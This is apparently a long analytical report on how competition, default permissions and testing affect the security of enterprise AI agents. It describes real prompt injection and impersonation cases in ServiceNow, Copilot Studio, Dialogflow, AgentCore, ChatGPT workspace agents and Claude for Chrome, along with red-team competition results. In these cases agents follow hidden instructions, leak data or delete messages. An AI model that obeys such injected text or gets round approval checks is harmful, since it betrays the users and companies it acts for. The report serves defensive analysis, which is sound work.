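The release-time formula assumes a finite stock of flaws that testing gradually removes. This is reasonable for ordinary bugs, such as a form that skips a permission check, because correcting the code removes the flaw. But blocking one wording of a prompt injection attack leaves the underlying flaw in place. Testing might therefore remove very little of the risk each week, in which case *b* in the formula would be close to zero.

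In the earlier example, competition from a rival moved the vendor's release from week 46 to week 18. The lost 28 weeks of testing would have removed 30 of the 100 flaws, or fewer than three if *b* were 0.001 instead of 0.05. If *b* is below 0.005, even the first week of testing costs more than it saves, so a vendor would release at once even without a rival.

Competition matters more at intermediate values of *b*, where testing is slow but still useful. At a *b* of 0.01, a vendor without a rival would test for 69 weeks and remove half the flaws, while a vendor with a rival would still release at once. Whether a race made agents more vulnerable to injection therefore depends on how much testing can achieve.

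Testing an agent against a fixed list of attacks appears to achieve more than it does. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected prompt injections from real websites and tried them on seven models browsing the web for a user. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When software revised each failed attack, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to between 31% and 95%, depending on the model. A vendor could spend months getting a fixed list of attacks down to zero and remain nearly as exposed to an attacker who adapts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) likewise warns that passing fixed tests gives a false sense of security.

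Still, *b* isn't zero, because newer models resist prompt injection better. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested four successive Gemini models at Google DeepMind against an automated attacker. The share of scenarios in which a model withstood 150 attempts rose from 3% to 31%, 34% and then 87%. The researchers had switched off Google's other defences, so these rates describe the models alone. The attacks aimed at harmless but unrequested actions. The last increase coincided with a move from Google's Flash models to Gemini 4 Argon, so the different kind of model may explain part of it.

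Attackers benefit from better models too. When an older Gemini model ran the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon withstood all of them within 150 attempts. Its 87% score was against attacks that Gemini 4 Argon itself ran, and it fell to 66% when the attacker could make up to 320 attempts. While an agent vendor waits for a more resistant model, attackers may therefore upgrade too. Kurakin and colleagues advise against relying on stronger models alone.

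Anderson's paper contains a similar argument about ordinary bugs, and a remedy. If defenders find 100,000 of a product's million bugs in a year and an attacker finds one, there is only a 10% chance that the defenders already know about the attacker's bug. More testing improves those odds slowly, but a single change can sometimes remove a whole class of bugs, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program) eliminates one type of memory error, or when parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

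Prompt injection has no such cure inside the model, but a vendor can limit the damage from outside it. David C recommends focusing on safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, and suggests not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held used ordinary code to check each response before it reached the user, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The test used specific secrets planted for the model to guard. Protecting a sales agent is harder because it must send some customer data to some people, so the code needs a rule for which data may go to whom.

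*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, another defence that works outside the model. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, and attacks adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. According to the paper, the test used one weak attack on one weak model, so the low rates may be due as much to the attack's weakness as to the defence.

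Together these results suggest that extra time would help most if a vendor spent it on redesign. Six more months of searching for bad wordings would probably achieve little, but using that time to build rules for what an agent may send, and to whom, could prevent leaks even when an injection succeeds. Some redesigns need little extra time but make the product less useful. One proposal would reduce an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. According to the news site The Record, the proposal's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

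A vendor loses sales while a release is delayed. If its safeguards restrict the agent, it also loses sales after launch, for as long as the agent has to compete with less restricted ones. Competition could therefore weaken safeguards even at a vendor that never hurried a release.

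## What agents are allowed to do by default

A default is the setting a customer gets without changing anything. For an agent, the most important default is whose access it uses when it opens a record or sends an email. An agent that uses an employee's access can start work the day someone builds it, while one with its own account has to wait until an administrator creates the account and decides what it may reach. Using an employee's access makes for a better demonstration, but it also tends to give the agent far more access than its task requires.

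### Four sources of an agent's authority

An agent can act with the credentials of the person who built it, the person using it, a service account it shares with other software, or an identity of its own. Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that identify an account to other software.

The builder's credentials are the quickest to set up. Suppose an employee in customer support builds an agent that looks up orders. She is already signed in to the order database, so the agent can use her connection, and her colleagues can use the agent without their own database accounts. But through the agent, they can reach whatever she can. Security researchers at Microsoft reported in February 2026 that certain Copilot Studio tools use the builder's credentials by default. Builders often accept this for convenience while testing, then publish the agent unchanged. In one example the researchers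 give, a builder connects a help desk agent to internal customer tables and decides that users needn't sign in, since only colleagues will use it. They say such agents are surprisingly common and that security teams rarely get an alert when someone creates one.

OpenAI, which lets companies build workspace agents in ChatGPT, gives similar warnings. According to its *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, anyone who can use an agent that runs on its creator's connections may be able to read data or take actions as the creator. The company recommends using a service account instead. It can't make every agent use each user's own account, because some places where agents run don't allow it. Slack, the workplace chat service, can't pause a run to have each user sign in, so agents there generally rely on shared connections or ones the builder has set up, according to the *Workspace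 agents security overview* (2026).

When an agent uses the credentials of the person running it, the company's existing permissions apply, so nobody has to design new ones before launch. A junior salesperson's agent can't open payroll records because the salesperson can't. This arrangement is awkward for an agent that starts by itself at night, when no user is signed in, and risky when a senior person uses an agent to read something a stranger or a junior colleague wrote.

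AppOmni, a company that sells security for business software, demonstrated this risk in 2025 on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to run IT support and other internal services. A test user who could only create support tickets hid instructions in the description of one. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise that ticket, the agent followed the instructions using the administrator's access. It copied text from a ticket the test user wasn't allowed to read and put it in the test user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

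A service account belongs to software rather than a person, which suits scheduled work, and a vendor can create one automatically. Because one account may serve many agents, its permissions tend to cover whatever any of them might need. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the account that Google's Vertex AI platform assigned to new agents. By default, that account could read every file stored in the customer's cloud project, so an attacker who took over one agent could have read them too. Tenable, another security company, found a related problem in Dialogflow, Google's chatbot platform. Some tools ran under a Google account with broad permissions, so a person allowed to edit an agent's tools could start programs that their own account had no right to start.

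Mixing accounts also makes incidents harder to investigate. When an agent works across several systems, one may log the employee's name, another a service account and a third only a token. Fotis Chantzis, who leads agent security at OpenAI, told 1Password that "without attribution, we lose governance".

Giving each agent its own identity solves much of that problem, because administrators can see what each agent did and switch one off without affecting the others. It is also the slowest of the four options to set up, because the vendor needs a directory that can hold agents, which Microsoft finished only in April 2026, and the customer has to decide what each agent may do.

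The starter toolkit for Amazon's AgentCore platform creates a role, or set of permissions, for a new agent. Unit 42 found that the default role extended across the customer's whole AWS account. An attacker who compromised one agent could download the other agents' software, find the identifiers of their stored conversations in it, and then read or alter those conversations. The compromised agent could also start other agents that had more privileges. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* promotes the automatic roles as "Instant Setup" and advises customers to narrow them when they move to production. After Unit 42's report, AWS added a warning to its documentation and said the roles should "never be used in a production system".

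### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow's agents normally act with the access of the person using them, so the platform has to know who that person is. In October 2025 AppOmni reported that an outsider could impersonate any employee of a ServiceNow customer by supplying that employee's email address. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), and TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

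Part of the system behind ServiceNow's AI agents was an older chatbot, Virtual Agent, which matched each request to a fixed workflow such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Employees could use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. To allow this, ServiceNow authenticated each outside connection with a static secret, a password that never changes. A feature called auto-linking then matched the user to a ServiceNow account, so the chatbot acted with that person's permissions. Willing (2026) notes in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* that Virtual Agent was considered fairly low-risk because its workflows could do only what developers had explicitly allowed.

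ServiceNow reused both mechanisms when its new agent application, Now Assist AI Agents, added connections for outside AI agents. These shipped with the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it could use it against any company that had the connections switched on. The connections also accepted an email address as proof of identity, with no second check such as a code from the employee's phone.

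AppOmni considers these two mistakes fairly minor by themselves. An impostor could send messages in an employee's name, but the replies went to a preset address that the impostor didn't control. The main danger was that a message might fool IT support staff.

Two other parts of the agent application turned an impersonation problem into a possible takeover. An internal workflow could run any active agent the impersonated user had permission to use, even if the customer had never made that agent available in a chat channel. ServiceNow also installed for every customer a sample agent that could create records in any table, including those that store user accounts and administrator rights. An outsider posing as an administrator could therefore have the agent create a new administrator account, as AppOmni did in a test.

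As a safeguard, the sample agent's record-creating tool asked for confirmation each time. But the agent asked the person in the conversation, who was the impostor and could answer without seeing the question. An approval step protects a company only if the request reaches someone whose identity the platform has properly checked.

ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October, a week after AppOmni reported it, by changing the secrets and removing the sample agent. The company said it knew of no attacks on customers, according to Willing. AppOmni argues that requiring a second proof of identity by default would have stopped the impersonation. ServiceNow already let customers require one for any connection, but it shipped the new connections without that requirement.

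AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The company sells a product to prevent such problems, so its ranking deserves less weight than its technical account, which clearly separates the older design from the newer choices. The static secret and auto-linking came from the chatbot. The agent product introduced the secret shared by all customers, the weak identity check on the new connections and the powerful sample agent.

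These newer choices could be signs of a rushed launch, since giving each customer a different secret is ordinary practice and needs no research. But AppOmni guesses that ServiceNow wanted a smoother experience for users, and a vendor without rivals could want that too. ServiceNow repaired the problem quickly, which suggests that fixing it before release wouldn't have delayed the launch for long. A careful review might have caught it in days.

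### Agents that can call other agents

In AppOmni's experiment with the support ticket, the agent that read the ticket couldn't edit records, so it found another agent that could and passed the job to it. ServiceNow calls this agent discovery, and three defaults made it possible. Both language models that customers could choose supported it, ServiceNow automatically put agents on the same chat channel into one team, and it marked each agent as discoverable when a customer published it. AppOmni says customers often don't realise their agents share a team.

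ServiceNow does leave one permissive setting off by default, which would make all of an agent's tools run without supervision if any one of them does. AppOmni found that its attacks worked only when tools ran without human confirmation, and it advises customers to require confirmation for any tool that changes records or sends email. Separating agents into small teams also helps, because an agent that follows an injected instruction can then enlist only the other agents in its team.

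AppOmni's Aaron Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow also said the feature worked as intended. It clarified its documentation, but TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that the company would not change the feature.

Microsoft made a similar choice with Connected Agents, a Copilot Studio feature that it unveiled in May 2025 and turned on by default for every new agent. The feature lets one agent use another's tools and knowledge, so a company can build an email tool once and reuse it. *Connected Agents*, from Zenity Labs, a security company's research arm, describes a customer service agent that sends email from a company's official address. A departing employee with access to the same Copilot Studio environment could connect a separate agent to the customer service agent and send messages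 in the company's name.

That example combines two defaults. The email tool runs on its builder's connection, as customer service email must, and Connected Agents opens that connection to other people's agents. If the tool required each user to sign in, the departing employee's messages wouldn't come from the official mailbox.

Zenity also found that an agent's owner couldn't see in Copilot Studio which other agents had connected to it. Calls from other agents didn't appear in its Activity tab, the action log that Microsoft shipped with its autonomous agents in March 2025. Microsoft announced the feature that lets agents call each other two months after that. A control's launch date is therefore weak evidence of whether it still covers the product a year later.

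*Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* (Underhill, 2025) brought Zenity's findings to wider attention in December. A journalist then asked Microsoft about the default, and a spokesperson replied that turning the feature off universally "would break core scenarios for customers who rely on agent collaboration". Microsoft recommended turning it off for agents that have sensitive knowledge or tools that don't require users to sign in. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury agreed that the feature wasn't a vulnerability, but called it "an unfortunate mishap that creates risk", according to ZDNET's *Microsoft and ServiceNow's exploitable agents reveal a growing — and preventable* (2026). Microsoft also told ZDNET that its identity system for agents doesn't by itself raise an alert for every attack that passes from one agent to another.

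### Shared environments and stolen keys

Agents can also gain access to each other without any setting that allows it, if the vendor runs them in the same environment. Google's Dialogflow CX lets developers add Python code to a chatbot, for instance to check what a customer has typed. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) found that all the agents in a customer's cloud project that used this feature ran their code in a single environment managed by Google. The code could change a file that controlled how it ran. Someone with permission to edit one of these agents could therefore change how all of them behaved, read their conversations and make them ask customers for passwords.

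The attacker had to be a malicious insider or to have taken over a developer's account, which makes the flaw much harder to use than BodySnatcher. Varonis and Google know of no attacks. But the permission the attacker needed looked like a right to edit a chatbot's script, and The Hacker News (2026) points out that it actually let people run code. An administrator could easily have granted it to people who would never have been given a programmer's access. Customers couldn't inspect the environment, and their logs didn't record changes made inside it.

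Google took about seven months to resolve the problem fully, while ServiceNow resolved BodySnatcher in a week. ServiceNow could replace a secret and delete an agent, but Google's weakness was in how its service ran code. Separating the agents would have been easier before customers depended on the shared environment, and extra time before launch might have produced that kind of safeguard.

Amazon's AgentCore had a more familiar weakness. Its agents can run code in a sandbox, an isolated space meant to contain whatever the code does, and a helper function installs extra software packages on request. The helper put the package's name directly into a command, so an attacker who could influence the name could add other commands, much as in SQL injection. If the customer had given the sandbox a role, those commands could fetch the role's temporary credentials.

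AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) attributes the flaw to an incomplete list of forbidden characters. AWS released a stricter check in April 2026, but a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust got around that too. According to Smith's *A Package Name Was All It Took* (2026), the version AWS released in July makes the system treat the whole name as text, much as parameterised queries do with database input. For customers who couldn't upgrade, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) recommended not passing untrusted or model-generated text to the helper. If an application had to accept package names that weren't fixed in advance, AWS advised developers to check each one against strict naming rules first.

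The damage in this case depended on the role the customer had attached to the sandbox. The isolation held, and an attacker gained only the access that role allowed. If there was no role, there were no such credentials to steal. A broad role could expose a large part of the company's cloud account.

Many companies that used Drift, a website chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft, had connected it to their Salesforce databases. Each connection used an OAuth token, a key that lets one program into another without a password. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems. Google's threat researchers put the number of potentially affected organisations at more than 700, and the victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks.

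The attackers had the access tokens, so neither resistance to prompt injection nor an approval step inside the chat agent would have stopped them. Standing connections like these keep working when no employee is signed in, which makes them convenient and also lets a thief use them. Companies connected their software this way long before anyone sold agents, but an agent that does more work needs more connections. Tokens with narrower permissions and shorter lifetimes would have reduced the loss.

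### When the agent has to ask first

Requiring human approval is the default that most directly limits what an agent can do. In OpenAI's workspace agents, any action that changes something in a connected app, such as sending an email or deleting a file, is set to "Always ask" unless the agent's builder changes the setting. Copilot Studio has instead let the model decide when to ask. For companies on the Enterprise plan, OpenAI's workspace agents were also off at launch until an administrator enabled them.

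OpenAI's safer default could be bypassed. People build workspace agents by describing what they want in a chat window. Zenity Labs found in June 2026 that a web link could put instructions into that window, and that the agent builder would follow them as soon as the page opened. Those instructions could also turn off approval. If an employee was signed in, had access to workspace agents and had already connected an app such as Outlook, clicking one link could create a hostile agent that could run on a schedule without asking anyone.

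OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after Zenity reported it. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* says OpenAI removed the link feature and detected no abuse. The flaw resembles the one in ServiceNow's sample agent. The approval step was on in both products, but ServiceNow let an impostor answer the approval request, and OpenAI let an outsider's text turn the step off. A person should have to approve any change that turns off approval, and should do so outside the conversation where the change was requested.

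Approval also takes more time as an agent is used more. If the refrigeration company's sales agent drafts 200 replies a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take 100 minutes, a substantial part of the time the agent was meant to save. If one reply in 10,000 results from an attack, the reviewer will see one about every 50 working days, after thousands of harmless ones. Few people would still be reading carefully by then. This is approval fatigue, in which reviewers see so many routine requests that they confirm them without thinking, so the reviews give the company little protection.

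The vendors' best argument against having agents ask for approval every time is a good one. An agent that stops at each step doesn't do much of the work, and customers who find the prompts annoying will probably turn them all off, including the few that matter.

The usual compromise is to ask less often about harmless actions. OpenAI gives ChatGPT users an option to approve the current action and allow later low-risk ones, while riskier actions may still need confirmation. It doesn't offer employees in company-managed workspaces a permanent "Always allow" for these app actions. But the builder of a workspace agent can set an app's actions to "Never ask" for everyone who uses the agent. A builder who finds the prompts inconvenient while testing can therefore remove them for colleagues who never see the setting.

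Fixed limits can replace some prompts. OpenAI lets builders restrict an agent's email tool to recipients at a particular domain, and no reviewer has to check that rule. This works well for an agent that writes only to colleagues but is less useful for a sales agent, whose job is to write to strangers. OpenAI also warns that such rules control what the agent may request but don't filter the data that comes back. A company could sensibly combine the two, with fixed limits for internal mail and human approval for external messages that contain customer records.

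### Whose job it is to change a risky default

Vendors argue that customers must configure their own agents because only customers know which data is sensitive and which employees should see it. A default that suits a hospital would make an agent useless to a small shop. The argument is stronger for some of these cases than others, as the table shows.

| Case | Vendor's view | What customers could do beforehand | Vendor's response |
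|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow agent discovery | Intended | Separate agents into teams, require confirmation | Clearer documentation |
| Copilot Studio Connected Agents | Intended | Turn it off for each agent | Advice on when to turn it off |
| AgentCore starter roles | For development and testing only | Write a narrower role | Warning in the documentation |
| BodySnatcher | Flaw | Require a second proof of identity | New secrets, sample agent removed |
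| Dialogflow CX shared environment | Flaw | Limit who can edit agents | Fixed by Google |
| OpenAI agent builder | Flaw | Limit who can use workspace agents | Link feature removed |

Vendors changed the product when they regarded the behaviour as a flaw, but mostly changed what they told customers when they regarded it as intended. Google's response to the Vertex AI findings falls between the two. Google revised its documentation and suggested that customers supply their own account with narrower permissions, and Unit 42 says Google has also changed the process for deploying agents.

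Documentation helps customers who read it and understand the risks. The main reply to the vendors is that most customers keep the defaults, and the reports on these products support this. Microsoft's security researchers say they repeatedly see small configuration choices become security gaps, and they name defaults as one cause. AppOmni describes customers who don't know their agents are in a team. Neither gives the share of customers who keep the defaults, so "most" is a plausible guess.

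The people who configure the agents are a better reason for doubt. Vendors sell these tools to employees who aren't programmers, and the builder in Microsoft's help desk example works in support. Such a person may know which records are confidential but not that an agent runs on its builder's credentials. AWS tells customers to audit their agents' roles and use past activity to generate narrower ones. A company with a security team can follow that advice, but a sales manager who built an agent quickly probably won't.

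Customers also need to see a problem before they can fix it, so it is hard to hold them responsible for a setting whose effects they can't observe. The owner of a Copilot Studio agent could turn off Connected Agents but couldn't tell from within the product whether anyone was using it. Dialogflow's customers couldn't see the shared environment at all.

Jonathan Wall, who runs Runloop, a platform for deploying agents, told ZDNET he would start from the opposite default, giving an agent access to almost nothing and adding only what its job strictly requires. Microsoft's objection would still apply, since some customers want their agents to cooperate from the start. But a vendor could ask the builder to choose when publishing an agent, and explain in a sentence what the choice exposes. One question per agent would cause little of the fatigue that comes from approving every action.

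Lack of time can explain some of these defaults better than others. Separating Dialogflow's agents would have taken engineering work, which a vendor in a hurry might well have put off. Turning Connected Agents off by default would only have meant changing an existing setting. Microsoft was still defending the default in early 2026, months after it introduced the feature, so a rushed launch can't be the reason it stayed on. Microsoft said it kept the default because customers wanted their agents to work together. Competition may strengthen that reason, because an agent looks better next to a rival's if it connects to others without any setup.

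OpenAI's choices suggest that competition alone doesn't determine what agents are allowed to do by default. Salesforce and Microsoft had been selling agents for a year or more when OpenAI released workspace agents, so it had a strong reason to make them easy to start. It still made approval the default and left the product turned off for Enterprise customers. It may have judged that by 2026 large companies wanted to see the controls before buying.

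## How much testing is done before release, and who can see it

OpenAI required approval by default in its workspace agents, but text in a web link could switch that requirement off. Finding this flaw required testing the finished product, because a language model by itself has no links to open and no approval setting to change. Outsiders rarely know how much of this testing a vendor did before release, partly because "testing" can mean several different things.

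### Four things to test

| Object of the test | What testers look at | A flaw they might find | Who can run the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Its answers to prompts and attacks | It often follows instructions hidden in a document | Model developer, outside researchers |
| Assembled agent | What the model does with its tools, data and instructions | It places a customer's order twice | Platform vendor, customer |
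| Surrounding software | Logins, connections and the code that runs commands | All customers share one secret, as in BodySnatcher | Platform vendor, security researchers |
| Customer's configuration | One company's permissions, tools and settings | A help desk agent runs on its builder's credentials | Customer |

The refrigeration company can use a test of the model to estimate how often its sales agent might obey a stranger's message. Whether the agent would then find other customers' contracts depends on access the company granted after the test, so the test couldn't cover it.

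Testers of an assembled agent have to check what it did as well as what it said. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a Salesforce test in which an agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 order. The agent gave a good reply, used the right tools and took the steps in the right order. The testers caught the mistake only when they inspected the database afterwards and found that the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

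Flaws in the surrounding software can let an attacker misuse an agent however well its model resists attack. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports one such flaw in Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension that lets Claude click and type on web pages. A click could start any of nine built-in tasks, but the extension didn't check that a person had made the click. Another extension could fake it with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The security company Manifold found the flaw, and exploiting it didn't require hiding instructions in a web page.

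Customers have to test their own configurations because vendors can't try them all. If a platform offers five models and 20 tools that can each be on or off, customers can build more than five million different agents, even without counting differences in their instructions. A vendor can still test its default settings and the ready-made agents it ships. For example, the sample agent that made BodySnatcher so dangerous was the same for every ServiceNow customer.

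Vendors of business software often show buyers a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the controls a company uses to protect customers' data. The auditor might check that former employees lose their access and that engineers review changes to the code. These checks can expose weaknesses in how a vendor builds and runs the software around the agent. But the auditor can complete them without testing whether the agent follows instructions hidden in a web form, so a vendor with a good SOC 2 report can still have an agent that leaks the customer list when it reads such a form.

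### What vendors publish

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on how developers had tested 30 agent products, chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent had to be able to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things as well as read them, and handle loosely described tasks. It also needed a large following, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had joined one of several industry safety groups or commitments. It had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming. The 30 products were 13 enterprise platforms, 12 chat products and five browser agents.

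Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers, and a second person reviewed every entry. They ran no tests of their own. The entries describe the products as of 31 December 2025.

Eight of the fields concern safety. For enterprise platforms, the researchers found no public information in 69 of 104 safety fields, or 66%. The share was 60% for browser agents (24 of 40) and 44% for chat products (42 of 96). These percentages somewhat overstate how much vendors left out, because one of the eight fields lists known incidents. A blank there may only mean that nobody had reported any.

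Of the 30 products in the Index, 25 came with no internal safety results and 23 with no information about third-party testing. Only four (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a system card for the agent itself, and even that count may be too high. The Index's entry for Claude Code cites the system card of the model Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on misuse of agents, and elsewhere the paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card.

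None of the four is an enterprise platform. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise vendors mostly treat safety as compliance and data security. The vendors of seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described guardrails that customers could set up but said nothing about isolation.

HubSpot's Breeze, which lets companies build agents by filling in templates, shows what information a buyer typically gets. HubSpot lists compliance certifications including SOC 2, and says it uses PurpleLlama, a set of safety tools from Meta, to protect the model. It also says a company called PacketLabs carried out a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. But HubSpot published neither the method nor the results, so a buyer can't tell whether the testers tried prompt injection or only attacked the login page.

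Breeze's agents work mainly with the customer's own databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do outside the company. HubSpot also requires approval for actions by default. But agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval, so a buyer would want to know how they behaved in tests.

A vendor that publishes nothing may still have tested thoroughly. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they couldn't find information and used "None" only for confirmed absences. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23% responded, and only four companies offered substantive comments. Salesforce has tests that outsiders can't inspect. *Salesforce Koa* (2026), a paper on the company's own language model, describes an internal test of how well models call the tools used in production. That test measures competence and doesn't show whether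 Salesforce also tests its agents against attackers.

Vendors have some good reasons to keep the details of their testing secret, since a detailed report could help attackers. But secrecy also removes a reason to test for longer, because buyers can't tell which vendors were more careful and so can't reward them for it. Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones.

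Public information was scarce before the 2025 Index too. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 systems available at the end of 2024 and found internal safety results for five and external ones for six, less than 10% in each case. The later Index has higher shares, but it dropped academic projects and concentrated on large companies, so the figures don't establish that vendors became more open.

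Some developers published more in 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work on site to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Microsoft and Salesforce released public test suites for business agents. These make it easier for customers to test an agent, but they don't show how a vendor's product performed. Salesforce's published scores, for example, come from models running inside a reference agent that its researchers built.

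### What Salesforce's researchers found after Agentforce was on sale

In May 2025, about seven months after Agentforce became generally available, Salesforce published one of the first detailed tests of agents that handle customer data. For *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) filled two Salesforce systems with invented records, one for a company selling to businesses and one for a company selling to consumers. They gave nine language models tools to search these records and tested them on 19 kinds of task, such as assigning a support case to the right team or spotting an invalid combination of products in a quote.

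The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 58% of the consumer company's tasks when it received all the details at once. No model completed more than 35% of either company's tasks when it had to get missing details from a simulated user. The researchers read 20 of Gemini's failed conversations and found that in nine of them it hadn't requested all the details the task required.

The researchers also asked the agents for information they should have refused to reveal, such as another customer's phone number, internal sales figures or unpublished pricing rules. With ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3% of these requests. Telling the models to protect confidential information helped, but refusal rates remained far too low. For single questions at the company that sells to businesses, GPT-4o's rate rose from zero to 34%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from almost zero to 24%. With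 the same instruction, Gemini's score on two ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 39% to 33%. The instruction usually worked less well in longer conversations.

The researchers tested an agent that could search the records freely, not Agentforce, whose customers can limit what an agent can read. The results still suggest that a customer who doesn't set those limits shouldn't rely on the model to withhold confidential information.

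The test is relevant to release timing because it used nothing invented after the launch. GPT-4o had been available for several months when Salesforce began selling Agentforce, and a vendor could have tested in an afternoon whether an agent built on it would give out another customer's phone number. Salesforce may have done so. The public learned of the problem when the paper came out, but the company could have known much earlier.

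The newer *CRM-Agent-Bench*, dated 2 December 2026, has a stricter standard for success. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement, which can include leaving certain records untouched. Banerjee and colleagues ran 16 models on 555 tasks. Success rates ranged from 64% to 84%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest. The tasks differ from those in the 2025 test, so the higher scores are not a precise measure of progress.

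Of the 555 tasks, 165 explicitly prohibited something, such as using a particular tool or changing a protected record. The agents respected every prohibition in 91% of attempts at these tasks, but they did so and completed the job correctly in only 67%. The remaining 9% includes attempts in which the software blocked a forbidden tool call, so not all of them would have caused harm. A customer that looked only at the 91% could mistake an agent that does very little for a safe one.

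Customer support was the hardest area, with an average success rate of 56%. The ready-made agent that Salesforce put on sale at Agentforce's launch did customer support.

Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 86% over three rounds of the same tests, but passed only 78% of the tasks all three times. A vendor that runs each task only once before release will miss some of the failures its customers later encounter.

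### Paying people to break agents

In Salesforce's tests, language models played the simulated users who made hostile requests. The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested agents against human attackers in a public competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents leak private data, take forbidden actions or break other rules in 44 scenarios. The agents ran on 22 models and had simulated tools, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

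Participants attempted about 1.8 million attacks, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model in every scenario. Those typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those hidden in data the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. The second figure matters more for a sales agent that reads web forms, since the attacker never talks to it directly. More capable models weren't consistently harder to attack.

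Several of the models hadn't yet been released, so developers can use a competition like this to test models before launch. But the scenarios used simplified tools, and an agent product has its own permissions and filters, so a 27.1% success rate against these agents doesn't mean that Agentforce or Copilot Studio would have failed as often.

A second competition, held in late 2025, focused on hidden instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email told the agent to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of urgent emails, which would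 have looked normal to the user.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't comparable with the 27.1% from the spring, because the organisers changed the scenarios, the models and the definition of success. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew which tool call they needed to trigger. A real attacker would rarely know that much, but could keep trying over several exchanges, which the rules didn't allow.

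Gray Swan has since made the competition a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August. It also describes a three-week contest, co-sponsored by Reflection, that pays people for hidden-instruction attacks. This contest comes closer to testing what customers buy because it targets production agent harnesses, the software that real products use to run their models.

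Recent tests still find many successful attacks. *INFUSE*, a test published in October 2026, found that hidden-instruction attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across the models it covered, several of them a year or more old. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4% of the time, but the model completed just 53% of its tasks while under attack, compared with 75% otherwise. A low attack success rate is less impressive if the agent stops working whenever it encounters something suspicious.

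### Claude for Chrome and previews as tests

A preview lets a vendor test an agent on real work before declaring it finished. Claude for Chrome is a good case to study because Anthropic published attack rates at each stage of its release. Companies use it even though it isn't an enterprise platform, and it reads untrusted pages while signed in to the user's accounts.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial of the browser extension for 1,000 subscribers on 26 August 2025. The company had tested it on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. Without special safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, Claude followed instructions in an email supposedly from the employer's security team and deleted messages without asking the user. New safeguards, including better instructions and blocks on some categories of website, cut the success rate to 11.2%. For four types of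 attack that work only in browsers, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

Anthropic argued that internal tests couldn't reproduce all the websites people visit and the requests they make. It asked for volunteers whose work wasn't safety-critical and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it was wise to let such an agent act unsupervised. Anthropic had measured that rate with the agent running autonomously, which wasn't the default setting.

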